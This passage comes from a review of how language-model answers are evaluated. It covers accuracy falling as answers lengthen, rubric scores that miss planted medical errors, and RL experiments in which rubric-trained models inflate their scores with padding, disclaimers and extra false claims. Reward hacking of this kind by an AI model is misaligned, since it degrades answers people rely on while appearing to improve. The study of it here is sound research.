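*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, by Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), reports a similar decline in long summaries. They divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part, from 0 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of the longest Wikipedia texts, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B's summaries showed no consistent decline. In another trial, summarizing a document in pieces and merging the results raised the last part's score from 0.64 to 0.75,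 so a weak ending isn't inevitable.

A newer model made more errors when it said more. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models for everything they knew about subjects drawn from Wikipedia. When they raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, it gave an average of 23 facts per subject instead of 11. Recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. By those averages, the sources supported only about 69% of the added facts, and the number of facts they contradicted rose from roughly 0.7 to 2.1 per subject. One reason precision fell is that Opus left 90 of the 500 subjects blank at low effort but only 15 at high effort, and it presumably knew less about the subjects it had left blank.

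GPT-5.4 behaved differently, with slightly higher recall and precision at high effort than at low. But when the prompt asked for more facts, its recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4% and precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%.

Models that write longer answers are not necessarily less accurate. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), they tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7), apparently because more capable models write more. Jafari and colleagues saw a trade-off between precision and recall only in the model that wrote the most. Experiments that lengthen one model's answers are therefore better evidence of the effect of added content than comparisons between models.

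### A list of errors has no end

Before seeing an answer, a doctor can list ten facts it should contain, but nobody can list every wrong or unsafe statement it might include. If the right dose is 5 mg twice a day, for example, there is no limit to the number of wrong doses an answer could give. Rubrics such as HealthBench's can therefore miss unsafe advice.

Recall doesn't measure errors. As Amit and colleagues point out, an output that includes every required item has 100% recall even if 99% of its content is wrong. Giordano and Razniewski asked models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made 213 claims about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 claims about 43. A coverage metric can't detect these errors because there are no required facts about things that don't exist.

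To find such errors, an evaluator has to check every claim after the model has answered. That requires reference material covering anything the model might say, which is much harder to assemble than a list of ten facts. Giordano and Razniewski gathered up to 20 web documents on each subject, plus its Wikipedia article. When they collected 200 documents for a sample of subjects, the first 20 held only about 41% of the information, so some true claims would have looked unsupported.

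The asymmetry disappears when a complete record exists, like the Formula 1 timing data that Santillana used. Medicine and law have no such record.

Code has the same problem. A developer can list what the customer lookup function described earlier should do, but not everything an attacker might type. A field that accepts 20 characters from the 95 on a standard English keyboard has about 4 × 10³⁹ possible inputs. Each test shows that the function works for one input, but it is secure only if no input breaks it. A model's code can go from passing half the developer's tests to passing all of them while the same attack still works.

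Like an absence criterion, testing code against known attacks catches errors that someone anticipated. A better remedy is to write the code so that a class of attacks is impossible. In the safe version of the lookup function, a reviewer can rule out SQL injection by reading one line instead of trying inputs. Other flaws need other safeguards, and a test of whether the function works won't show whether those safeguards are present.

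### Severe errors hide in averages

Suppose an old model makes 500 minor errors and 10 severe ones in 10,000 claims, and a new model makes 400 minor errors and 20 severe ones in the same number of claims. The overall error rate falls from 5.1% to 4.2%, but severe errors double.

A score that combines coverage and harm can stay the same even when harm rises. If a severe error takes 50 points off an answer's score and occurs in 1 answer in 100, such errors lower the average by half a point. If they became five times as common, the average would fall by another two points, but a two-point gain from better coverage would cancel that out.

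Counting severe errors separately solves this problem but creates another, because a small test may contain none. When a test of *n* independent cases finds no severe error, the *rule of three* gives a rough upper limit for the true rate, at 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

The rule gives the highest error rate *p* at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 300 cases show no severe errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would be 10,000 answers a day in a service that gives a million.

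This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in none of its 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, which would put the upper limit on its under-triage rate for these conditions at 2.3%. But those responses came from variations on a few scenarios, so they give much less assurance than 128 different patients would.

Improvement is also hard to detect when errors are rare. A researcher needs about 4,700 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in severe errors from 1% of answers to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level. By the same standard, detecting a rise in recall from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 required facts per model, or 150 answers with ten facts each, if the facts are independent. A study with a few hundred answers can therefore show a clear gain in coverage but be too small to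 detect that severe errors have halved.

### Getting what you reward

Economists have studied a version of this problem in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. In one of their examples, a factory pays workers by the piece. If volume is easy to measure and quality isn't, workers may produce more at the expense of quality.

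In a simple version of their model, the worker puts effort *t*₁ into a measured task and *t*₂ into an unmeasured one. The cost to the worker depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂. The employer sees *x*, a noisy measure of *t*₁, and pays:

wage = *αx* + *β*

Here *β* is a fixed wage and *α* is the bonus rate. An extra hour on the first task raises expected pay by *α*, while an extra hour on the second takes just as much effort and earns nothing. If *α* is above zero, the worker does best by putting all the effort into the measured task. With no bonus, a worker who doesn't mind a certain amount of work is willing to divide it as the employer asks. When both tasks are essential, the employer may therefore do best by paying only a fixed wage, even if the measure of the first task is perfect.

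This result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive. For example, if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, a bonus for basic skills can improve both.

When the economic model is applied to a language model, "effort" has to mean something like the training and computing power that go into each quality, because a language model doesn't get tired or work for pay. Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the economic model this way in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* and prove that, under their assumptions, qualities the evaluation doesn't cover get less effort than would be best for the developer.

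An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce a divergence. Suppose coverage and avoiding errors are equally valuable, and that the level of each is the square root of the resources spent on it. Splitting one unit of resources evenly gives a level of 0.71 for both. Now suppose the developer scores only coverage, so training gives it twice the weight of avoiding errors. The result is an 80:20 split of resources. If the next model also has 2.5 times the resources, coverage gets 2 units and avoiding errors gets 0.5:

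| | Old model, even split | New model, 80:20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Total resources | 1 | 2.5 |
| Coverage | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Avoiding errors | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Coverage doubles and harm stays the same. With more than 2.5 times the resources, coverage would rise and harm would fall, though avoiding errors would still get less than its fair share of the resources. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that harm will stay flat or rise from one model to the next.

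Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one quality improves only that quality, which excludes the exception that Holmstrom and Milgrom found. But a model that learns more medicine can both fill gaps and correct mistakes. The two goals do compete when right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Experiments that train a model on one kind of score and count its errors before and after could show how often they compete in practice.

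*Goodhart's law* is the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four forms of the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. The "causal" form is the most relevant here. It occurs when a measure and a goal are correlated only because something else causes both, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

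In *Legal Research Bench*, accurate models wrote more, but the extra text was mostly headings, background and explanations of undisputed points. Rewarding length would probably produce more of this text but no additional correct statements of law. Rewarding coverage is better because a required fact is valuable in itself. But across existing models, high coverage may go with few errors only because knowing the subject leads to both. A model trained for coverage can also raise its score by mentioning more things, which doesn't prevent errors.

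### Divergence that isn't real

A coverage metric near its ceiling can make coverage look unrelated to harm. If ten models all score between 96% and 98%, their order is mostly noise and won't predict which model makes fewer errors. Real differences may appear on harder material. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the format of the input made little difference to recall until the input became very long. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the best and worst formats was 11.7 percentage points at 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 20.0 points at 512,000. Researchers can rule out a ceiling effect by adding harder items until the scores spread out, or by analysing only the items that some systems miss. Harm metrics close to zero need the same checks because they have little room to fall.

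A *harder test set* can hide a real improvement. If a company tests last year's model on short documents and this year's on long ones, the error rate may stay flat even though the new model is better. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that GLM-4.6's rate of inventing answers about things absent from the documents rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the documents grew longer. No single correction for document length would work for every model, since Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000. Running the old and new systems on the same questions avoids this problem.

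*False alarms* are harder to rule out. Suppose an automatic checker catches 90% of false claims but also flags 10% of true ones. An answer with 2 false claims gets an average of 3.6 flags if it makes 20 claims in total, and 5.6 if it makes 40. Apparent errors rise by more than half while real errors stay the same. False alarms also make progress look smaller. If the true error rate falls from 4% to 2%, the share of claims flagged falls only from 13.2% to 11.6%.

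Automatic checkers may also wrongly flag a larger share of the claims in fuller answers, because the extra facts are more obscure. Zhao and colleagues found that the automatic version of FActScore agreed with human checkers on only 70% of facts, mainly because it relied on a single Wikipedia page. It marked a true statement about the director of *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because the statement wasn't on the page about one of the film's actors. Their own checker, which also searched Google, agreed with humans on 89% of facts. The remaining 11% is larger than the error rate they measured in GPT-4o's biographies, so false alarms could explain part of the decline in measured accuracy as answers get longer.

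A good way to measure false alarms is to give the checker claims known to be true or false. Giordano and Razniewski gave theirs facts taken from Wikipedia, and it accepted 91.5% of them. When they made the facts false by swapping in details from other subjects, it accepted only 2.2%. It accepted 56.2% of facts taken from other web pages, partly because it failed to find the right passage and partly because some of those facts were unreliable. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the kind of fact, and researchers should estimate it separately for the short and long answers they are comparing. False alarms are less likely when the evidence contradicts a claim than when it merely fails to support it. Claude Opus 4.6's contradicted claims also rose with reasoning effort, so missing evidence is unlikely to explain all of its fall in precision.

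Finally, a *changed denominator* can create or hide a divergence. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that most models invented more answers as documents grew longer. Yet the share of models that invented answers to fewer than 10% of trick questions barely changed, from 7 of 35 (20%) with documents of 32,000 tokens to 5 of 26 (19%) with documents of 128,000 tokens. Nine models had dropped out of the longer test. The safest check is to publish the raw counts and compare the same systems on every question asked, including those they declined or failed to complete.

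These four explanations are unlikely to account for the increase in flawed code from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro on SusVibes. In the OpenHands agent program, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code for only about half of the tasks, so it was far from the ceiling. Both models were given the same 186 tasks, and the percentages are out of all 186. False alarms are the main doubt, because Endor Labs later excluded about a tenth of the tasks in its extended version of SusVibes because their security tests were too strict. If a similar share of the original tests were too strict, they could account for about 10 percentage points of flawed code, but the increase was 28 points.

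## Does training on checklist scores cause the divergence?

Training on checklist scores can cause the divergence, at least in small models. In several experiments, it made medical answers more complete, but the answers also contained more false claims or made the most important advice harder to find. Rewarding accuracy as well as coverage prevented much of the damage and kept most of the gain in coverage. None of the models trained in these experiments was a leading commercial model.

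### How a checklist becomes a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries out different answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. For a maths problem, a program can work out the reward by checking the final answer. An open question about someone's symptoms has no such check, so researchers often use a rubric instead. The model writes a batch of answers to each question, and a model judge marks every criterion as met or not met. The usual reward is:

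reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

If a criterion describes something undesirable, an answer that avoids it has the criterion's weight added to its score. Training then makes answers that score above the batch average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose the rubric for a question about a drug has nine presence criteria and one absence criterion, "contains no incorrect statements", all with equal weight. A short answer without errors covers five of the nine items and scores 6/10. A longer answer covers eight but makes a false claim, so it scores 8/10, and training favours it. A second false claim would not lower its score, because it has already failed the only criterion about errors.

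### Mistakes by the judge

Training on checklist scores can go wrong because the judge awards points that an answer hasn't earned, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to encourage, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

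Researchers at Scale AI trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and separate copies on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) assessed the results. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

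To find the judges' mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the same answers and rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met. The weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a point the answer only implied.

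Training with the weak judge raised the model's HealthBench score less than training with the strong judge. The original model scored 21.4. With the weak judge, its score rose to 29.3 by step 200 but fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9 and stayed close to that.

### The same panel, with and without the rubric

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the original medical model and the version trained with the strong judge answer the same 500 questions. When the panel of three judges compared the answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Mistakes by the training judge can't explain this reversal, because the panel made both comparisons.

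The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. The last column gives the change on a separate set of questions from HealthBench.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
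| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Under the panel's instructions, a 5 for factual correctness meant one or two incorrect claims, and a 3 meant three or four. A fall of 0.85 therefore means roughly one more incorrect claim per answer. Safety scores barely changed, so the panel evidently didn't consider most of the extra errors dangerous.

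Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The decline was also milder on HealthBench, where the panel preferred the original model on 57% of the questions with a clear winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors. But that can't explain the panel's ratings, because the model was trained on the other rubrics and the panel rated the answers without using rubrics. Length is a likelier reason, since training made the answers 2.8 times as long on the main test but only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench.

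### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that quality fell because the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the training collection. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, presence criteria added about 13 points to a reward out of 100. Failing every absence criterion would have lowered the reward by only about 4 points. The biggest improvement, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing more medicine.

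The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the number of incorrect claims rose too. The researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The trained model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, which is the length effect described in the previous section.

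One result fits the explanation less well. After training, the answers met slightly more of the factual correctness criteria (39.1%, up from 36.2%), but the panel rated them lower on factual correctness. Pass-or-fail marking may be the reason, since further errors can't lower the score on a criterion that an answer has already failed.

The study doesn't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, because the evidence for this is correlational. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results. They tried models of 14 and 32 billion parameters only with the weak judge, whose mistakes grew about as much as with the 7-billion-parameter model. The panel marked individual criteria about as reliably as human experts do, but the researchers didn't compare its overall preferences with those of doctors.

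The results may not carry over to much larger models either. HealthBench scores rose and hallucinations fell from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking, so whatever rewards OpenAI used did not produce the divergence.

### Changing only the reward

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, supply the missing experiment. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same medical questions and rubrics, then changed the reward. Their alternative, called FORK, splits an answer into sentences and defines precision as the share that are both correct and necessary. It then combines precision *P* with rubric coverage *R*:

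reward = (1 + *β*²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (*β*² × *P* + *R*)

With *β* = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. A higher *β* gives more weight to coverage.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to original model | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Standard checklist | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Checklist plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
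| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| FORK, *β* = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK with *β* = 1 kept about three-quarters of the standard reward's gain in coverage. With *β* = 1.25 it kept all of it (35.8%), with a precision of 49.0%. Since the starting model, questions and rubrics were the same, this is good evidence that the form of the reward causes much of the damage.

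Giving absence criteria more weight barely helped. Adding two general criteria, which required every claim to be correct and every part of the answer to be necessary, barely helped either. Pass-or-fail marking probably explains this as well. A long answer that has already failed such a criterion loses no more points for further errors, while each additional false sentence lowers FORK's precision.

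A true but unnecessary sentence lowers that precision figure as much as a false one, so the figure exaggerates the change in accuracy. On the seven-point scale, factual correctness was 4.90 for the original model, 3.77 after standard training and 4.81 with FORK. FORK prevented the decline but didn't make the answers more accurate than before. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73, so it still diverged from factual correctness, although the safety rating improved from 5.46 to 6.06.

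The preference percentages depend heavily on the judges' instructions. In both studies, judges were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues also had some of their models judged under different instructions. One model, trained with another version of the precision reward, wrote answers 2.8 times as long as the original model's. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the first instructions and 88.6% under the second. They did not include the standard checklist reward in this test, so it isn't clear how much of the 78.4% preference for the original model in the Scale AI study would remain under different instructions.

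### Burying the important advice

Physician-written criteria can test answers without relying on a judge's general preferences. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes checklist training on two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with three runs for each method. Qwen3-4B's full HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the benchmark's Consensus criteria, which cover such things as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

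When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both Consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in text.

The researchers blame the practice of adding up points, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy extras. They tested the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained the model with different rewards:

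| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Full score | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Standard sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Standard sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Standard sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with points only if a whole group passes | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

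Shorter answers and different weights made little difference. Marking the criteria together recovered about a third of the lost Consensus score without reducing coverage, so adding up separate points explains part of the decline. But no version of the reward in the table came close to the original model's 54.1.

Imitation worked better than any of these rewards. The researchers trained another copy on published example answers, each chosen from six because it had the highest checklist score. This copy scored 66.3 on the Consensus criteria and about 35 on the full benchmark. Choosing examples with a checklist therefore need not cause a divergence, although the comparison is confounded if more capable models wrote the examples.

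The effect of checklist rewards also varied by subject. On a similar measure of appropriateness, scores fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing tasks. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### A checklist that made answers shorter

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report training in which coverage and accuracy improved together. They condensed physician-written criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones. These include criteria against inventing clinical information, giving harmful advice and being verbose. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average. An answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses one for each undesirable thing it does, and the reward is the average.

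After this training, Qwen3-32B scored higher for both completeness and accuracy on HealthBench's original criteria. Its answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683. In one example, a user asked for a formatted note about a child with an ear infection. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, including a bulging eardrum. The trained model's note contained only what the user had supplied.

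The absence criteria may not be the only cause of the improvement. Training on HealthBench's own rubrics, which give most of their weight to presence, also shortened the answers, to 425 tokens. The questions came from the part of HealthBench about handling health data, and extra content is often a mistake in tasks of that kind, such as formatting a note. The training also penalized moving far from the original model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty of this kind protected the Consensus score, but only by preventing the model from learning much.

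Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still game the criteria in a short answer, for example with stock phrases. They don't report a count of false claims or a comparison by judges without a rubric, so their study can't rule out the problem the Scale AI researchers found.

### Paying for correct facts

A reward can also check claims directly instead of using a rubric. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a program that splits an answer into claims and looks for support in web search results. If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number with support, the reward is:

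reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *B*

*B* is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose *λ* and *μ* to set the balance between the three parts.

The first part is close to precision, which on its own would encourage short answers. The second part rewards additional correct facts, but each one adds less than the last, so going from 10 to 20 facts adds about as much as going from 20 to 40. The third part discourages irrelevant facts. In an early experiment without it, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

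Across six sets of questions, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and the number of correct facts per answer rose by 23%. The judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time. If these averages describe a typical answer, the number of unsupported claims per answer must have fallen by more than half, whatever the original hallucination rate was.

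The number of correct facts is only a rough measure of coverage. Chen and colleagues used versions of the same checking program for training and for the final test, so the results could partly reflect claims that suit the program. The reward also doesn't account for the severity of errors, so a lower hallucination rate doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous ones.

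## Do checklist scores fall when a harmful error is added?

When researchers added a single medical error to answers from OpenAI's HealthBench, the checklist score stayed the same more than half the time and sometimes rose. Scores fell most often for errors that a checklist's author could foresee, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait, and much less often for wrong doses.

### Changing one thing in an answer

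Two real answers to the same question differ in many ways, so comparing their scores can't show whether a rubric detects a particular mistake. In a *planted-error test*, researchers insert a known error into one answer, leave the rest unchanged, and grade both versions against the same rubric. If the two scores are equal, the grading missed the error.

Early tests of this kind examined automatic scores for summaries. A 2021 study, GO FIGURE, planted errors in reference summaries and found that ROUGE, a word-matching score, sometimes rose as the errors increased (described in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026).

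In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tried the method on model judges. They made 1,884 damaged versions of GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 500 prompts, with flaws such as wrong numbers, missing facts and faulty calculations. On average, the five judges missed the damage more than half the time. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. Judges did better when they had a reference answer.

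The test also included 516 harmless edits, such as paraphrases. Without them, a judge that marked down every edited answer would look perfect.

### Planting 13 kinds of medical error

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the rubrics of three medical benchmarks: HealthBench (a sample of 500 questions), HealthBench Professional, and LiveMedBench, which draws on clinical cases posted online. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models judged which of 13 kinds of error each answer could contain, since an answer that mentions no medicine can't have a wrong dose. If both agreed that an error was possible, a third model added it.

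A program checked that each edit was small. A dosage error, for instance, could add or remove only about six tokens. Another model checked that the intended error was present, that it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that the answer still read smoothly. The researchers retried failed edits once and discarded any that failed again. This left 1,921 pairs of answers for HealthBench, 1,723 for HealthBench Professional and 2,700 for LiveMedBench.

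Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 pairs from HealthBench, two to a pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. In one pair, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection, and the edited version suggested aspirin. Both reviewers thought this could harm the child, and one cited Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness linked to aspirin in children.

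The 80.3% may be somewhat high. Reviewers saw the changed words highlighted, and the paper mentions no harmless edits that would show how readily they answered yes. The two reviewers also disagreed on 31% of pairs. Many of these disagreements were over errors such as an invented study cited for a correct claim, where the harm depends on how much the citation sways the patient.

### Most scores stayed the same

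| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Flawed version scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

*Paired AUROC* is the chance that the grading ranks the original above the flawed version, with ties counted as half:

paired AUROC = (pairs where the original scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

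Suppose the original scores higher in three of ten pairs, ties in six and scores lower in one. Counting each tie as half, the result is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, about the same as HealthBench's. Perfect grading would get 1.0. Grading that missed every error would tie all ten pairs and get 0.5, the same as a coin toss would on average.

Chance probably explains some of the 31.1% of HealthBench pairs in which the original scored higher. When Farrow and colleagues had the same judge grade the same answers on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs. If chance explains all the cases where the flawed version won, and favours each version equally often, it also explains about 11 of the 31 percentage points. In that case, only about 20% of the planted errors lowered the score. The true share could be higher, because some flawed versions may have won for other reasons. For example, an invented study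 might earn credit under a criterion that rewards citing evidence.

### Which errors the rubrics caught

The results varied widely by type of error. The table shows HealthBench's results and the share of reviews that judged each type of error could change care. For the last column, three models labelled whether any of the criteria written for each question concerned the planted error.

| Planted error | Could change care | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
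|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: too little urgency | 100% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage: too much urgency | 72% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralization from limited evidence | 67% | 0.552 | 64% |
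| Wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Unwarranted confidence | 67% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Extra diagnosis without support | 72% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented study, statistic or guideline | 50% | 0.516 | 95% |
| Failure to ask for needed information | 56% | 0.335 (6 pairs) | 33% |

Reviewers unanimously judged that the wrong doses and thresholds they saw could change care, but the rubrics detected these errors little better than chance. A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will probably think of emergency care, but is unlikely to list every number an answer might get wrong. Even a criterion about the right drug may miss a wrong dose, because an answer that gives a hundred times the safe dose still meets "recommends paracetamol".

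Checklist scores also respond weakly to omissions, although a checklist should be good at detecting missing content. Removing a critical step left the score unchanged in 56% of pairs, and no question-specific criterion covered the missing step in about a third of the omissions. HealthBench therefore measures how well a response covers its criteria, which can leave out steps that a patient needs.

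Rubrics detected under-triage best, which makes the fall in OpenAI's urgent-error rate from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking more credible. Rising HealthBench scores are much weaker evidence that doses have become safer.

### More criteria, longer answers

HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, which helps explain its many ties. Across HealthBench questions, however, longer rubrics produced fewer ties but did not clearly improve paired AUROC. When the scores differed, the original answer scored higher 88% of the time on questions with the shortest rubrics and 68% on those with the longest. Most of the additional criteria were unrelated to the planted error, so they often broke ties at random.

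Errors were also harder to detect in longer answers. Farrow and colleagues repeated the HealthBench test with answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a weaker medical model whose typical answer was less than half as long as o3's. Paired AUROC was 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B and 0.608 for o3. Length explained only part of the difference, but if a newer model writes fuller answers, rubric scoring may miss more of its errors.

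### Would a better judge help?

A better judge detects some errors more reliably. On one set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, paired AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was much better than GPT-4.1 at detecting unsupported extra diagnoses (0.780 against 0.512), but no judge got above 0.55 on wrong thresholds.

Putting the right facts in the rubric can help more. Farrow and colleagues also tested rubrics on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The most detailed rubrics came from a system that had access to the source material, and 79% of their criteria checked specific facts. On the hardest hallucinations, these rubrics had a paired AUROC of 0.792. Removing the fact-checking criteria reduced the AUROC to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

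*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports a similar result for school exams. Six inexpensive judges graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave nearly the same scores.

Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer did not measurably change reliability (0.888, where 1 means judges are interchangeable). When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7 points out of 100.

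These results don't conflict with those of Farrow and colleagues. Judges can agree closely about whether an answer meets the listed criteria and still miss an error that isn't on the list. Lin's experiment had no planted errors and no human markers, so it shows that the judges were consistent but doesn't show whether they can catch errors. Exam questions also tend to have a narrower range of correct answers than patients' questions do.

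*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges by changing the rubric instead of the answer. The researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion in each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations and had a judge grade the same answers again. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". But if many of the others should have changed, some judges pay too little attention to what a criterion requires.

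### Adding criteria for known errors

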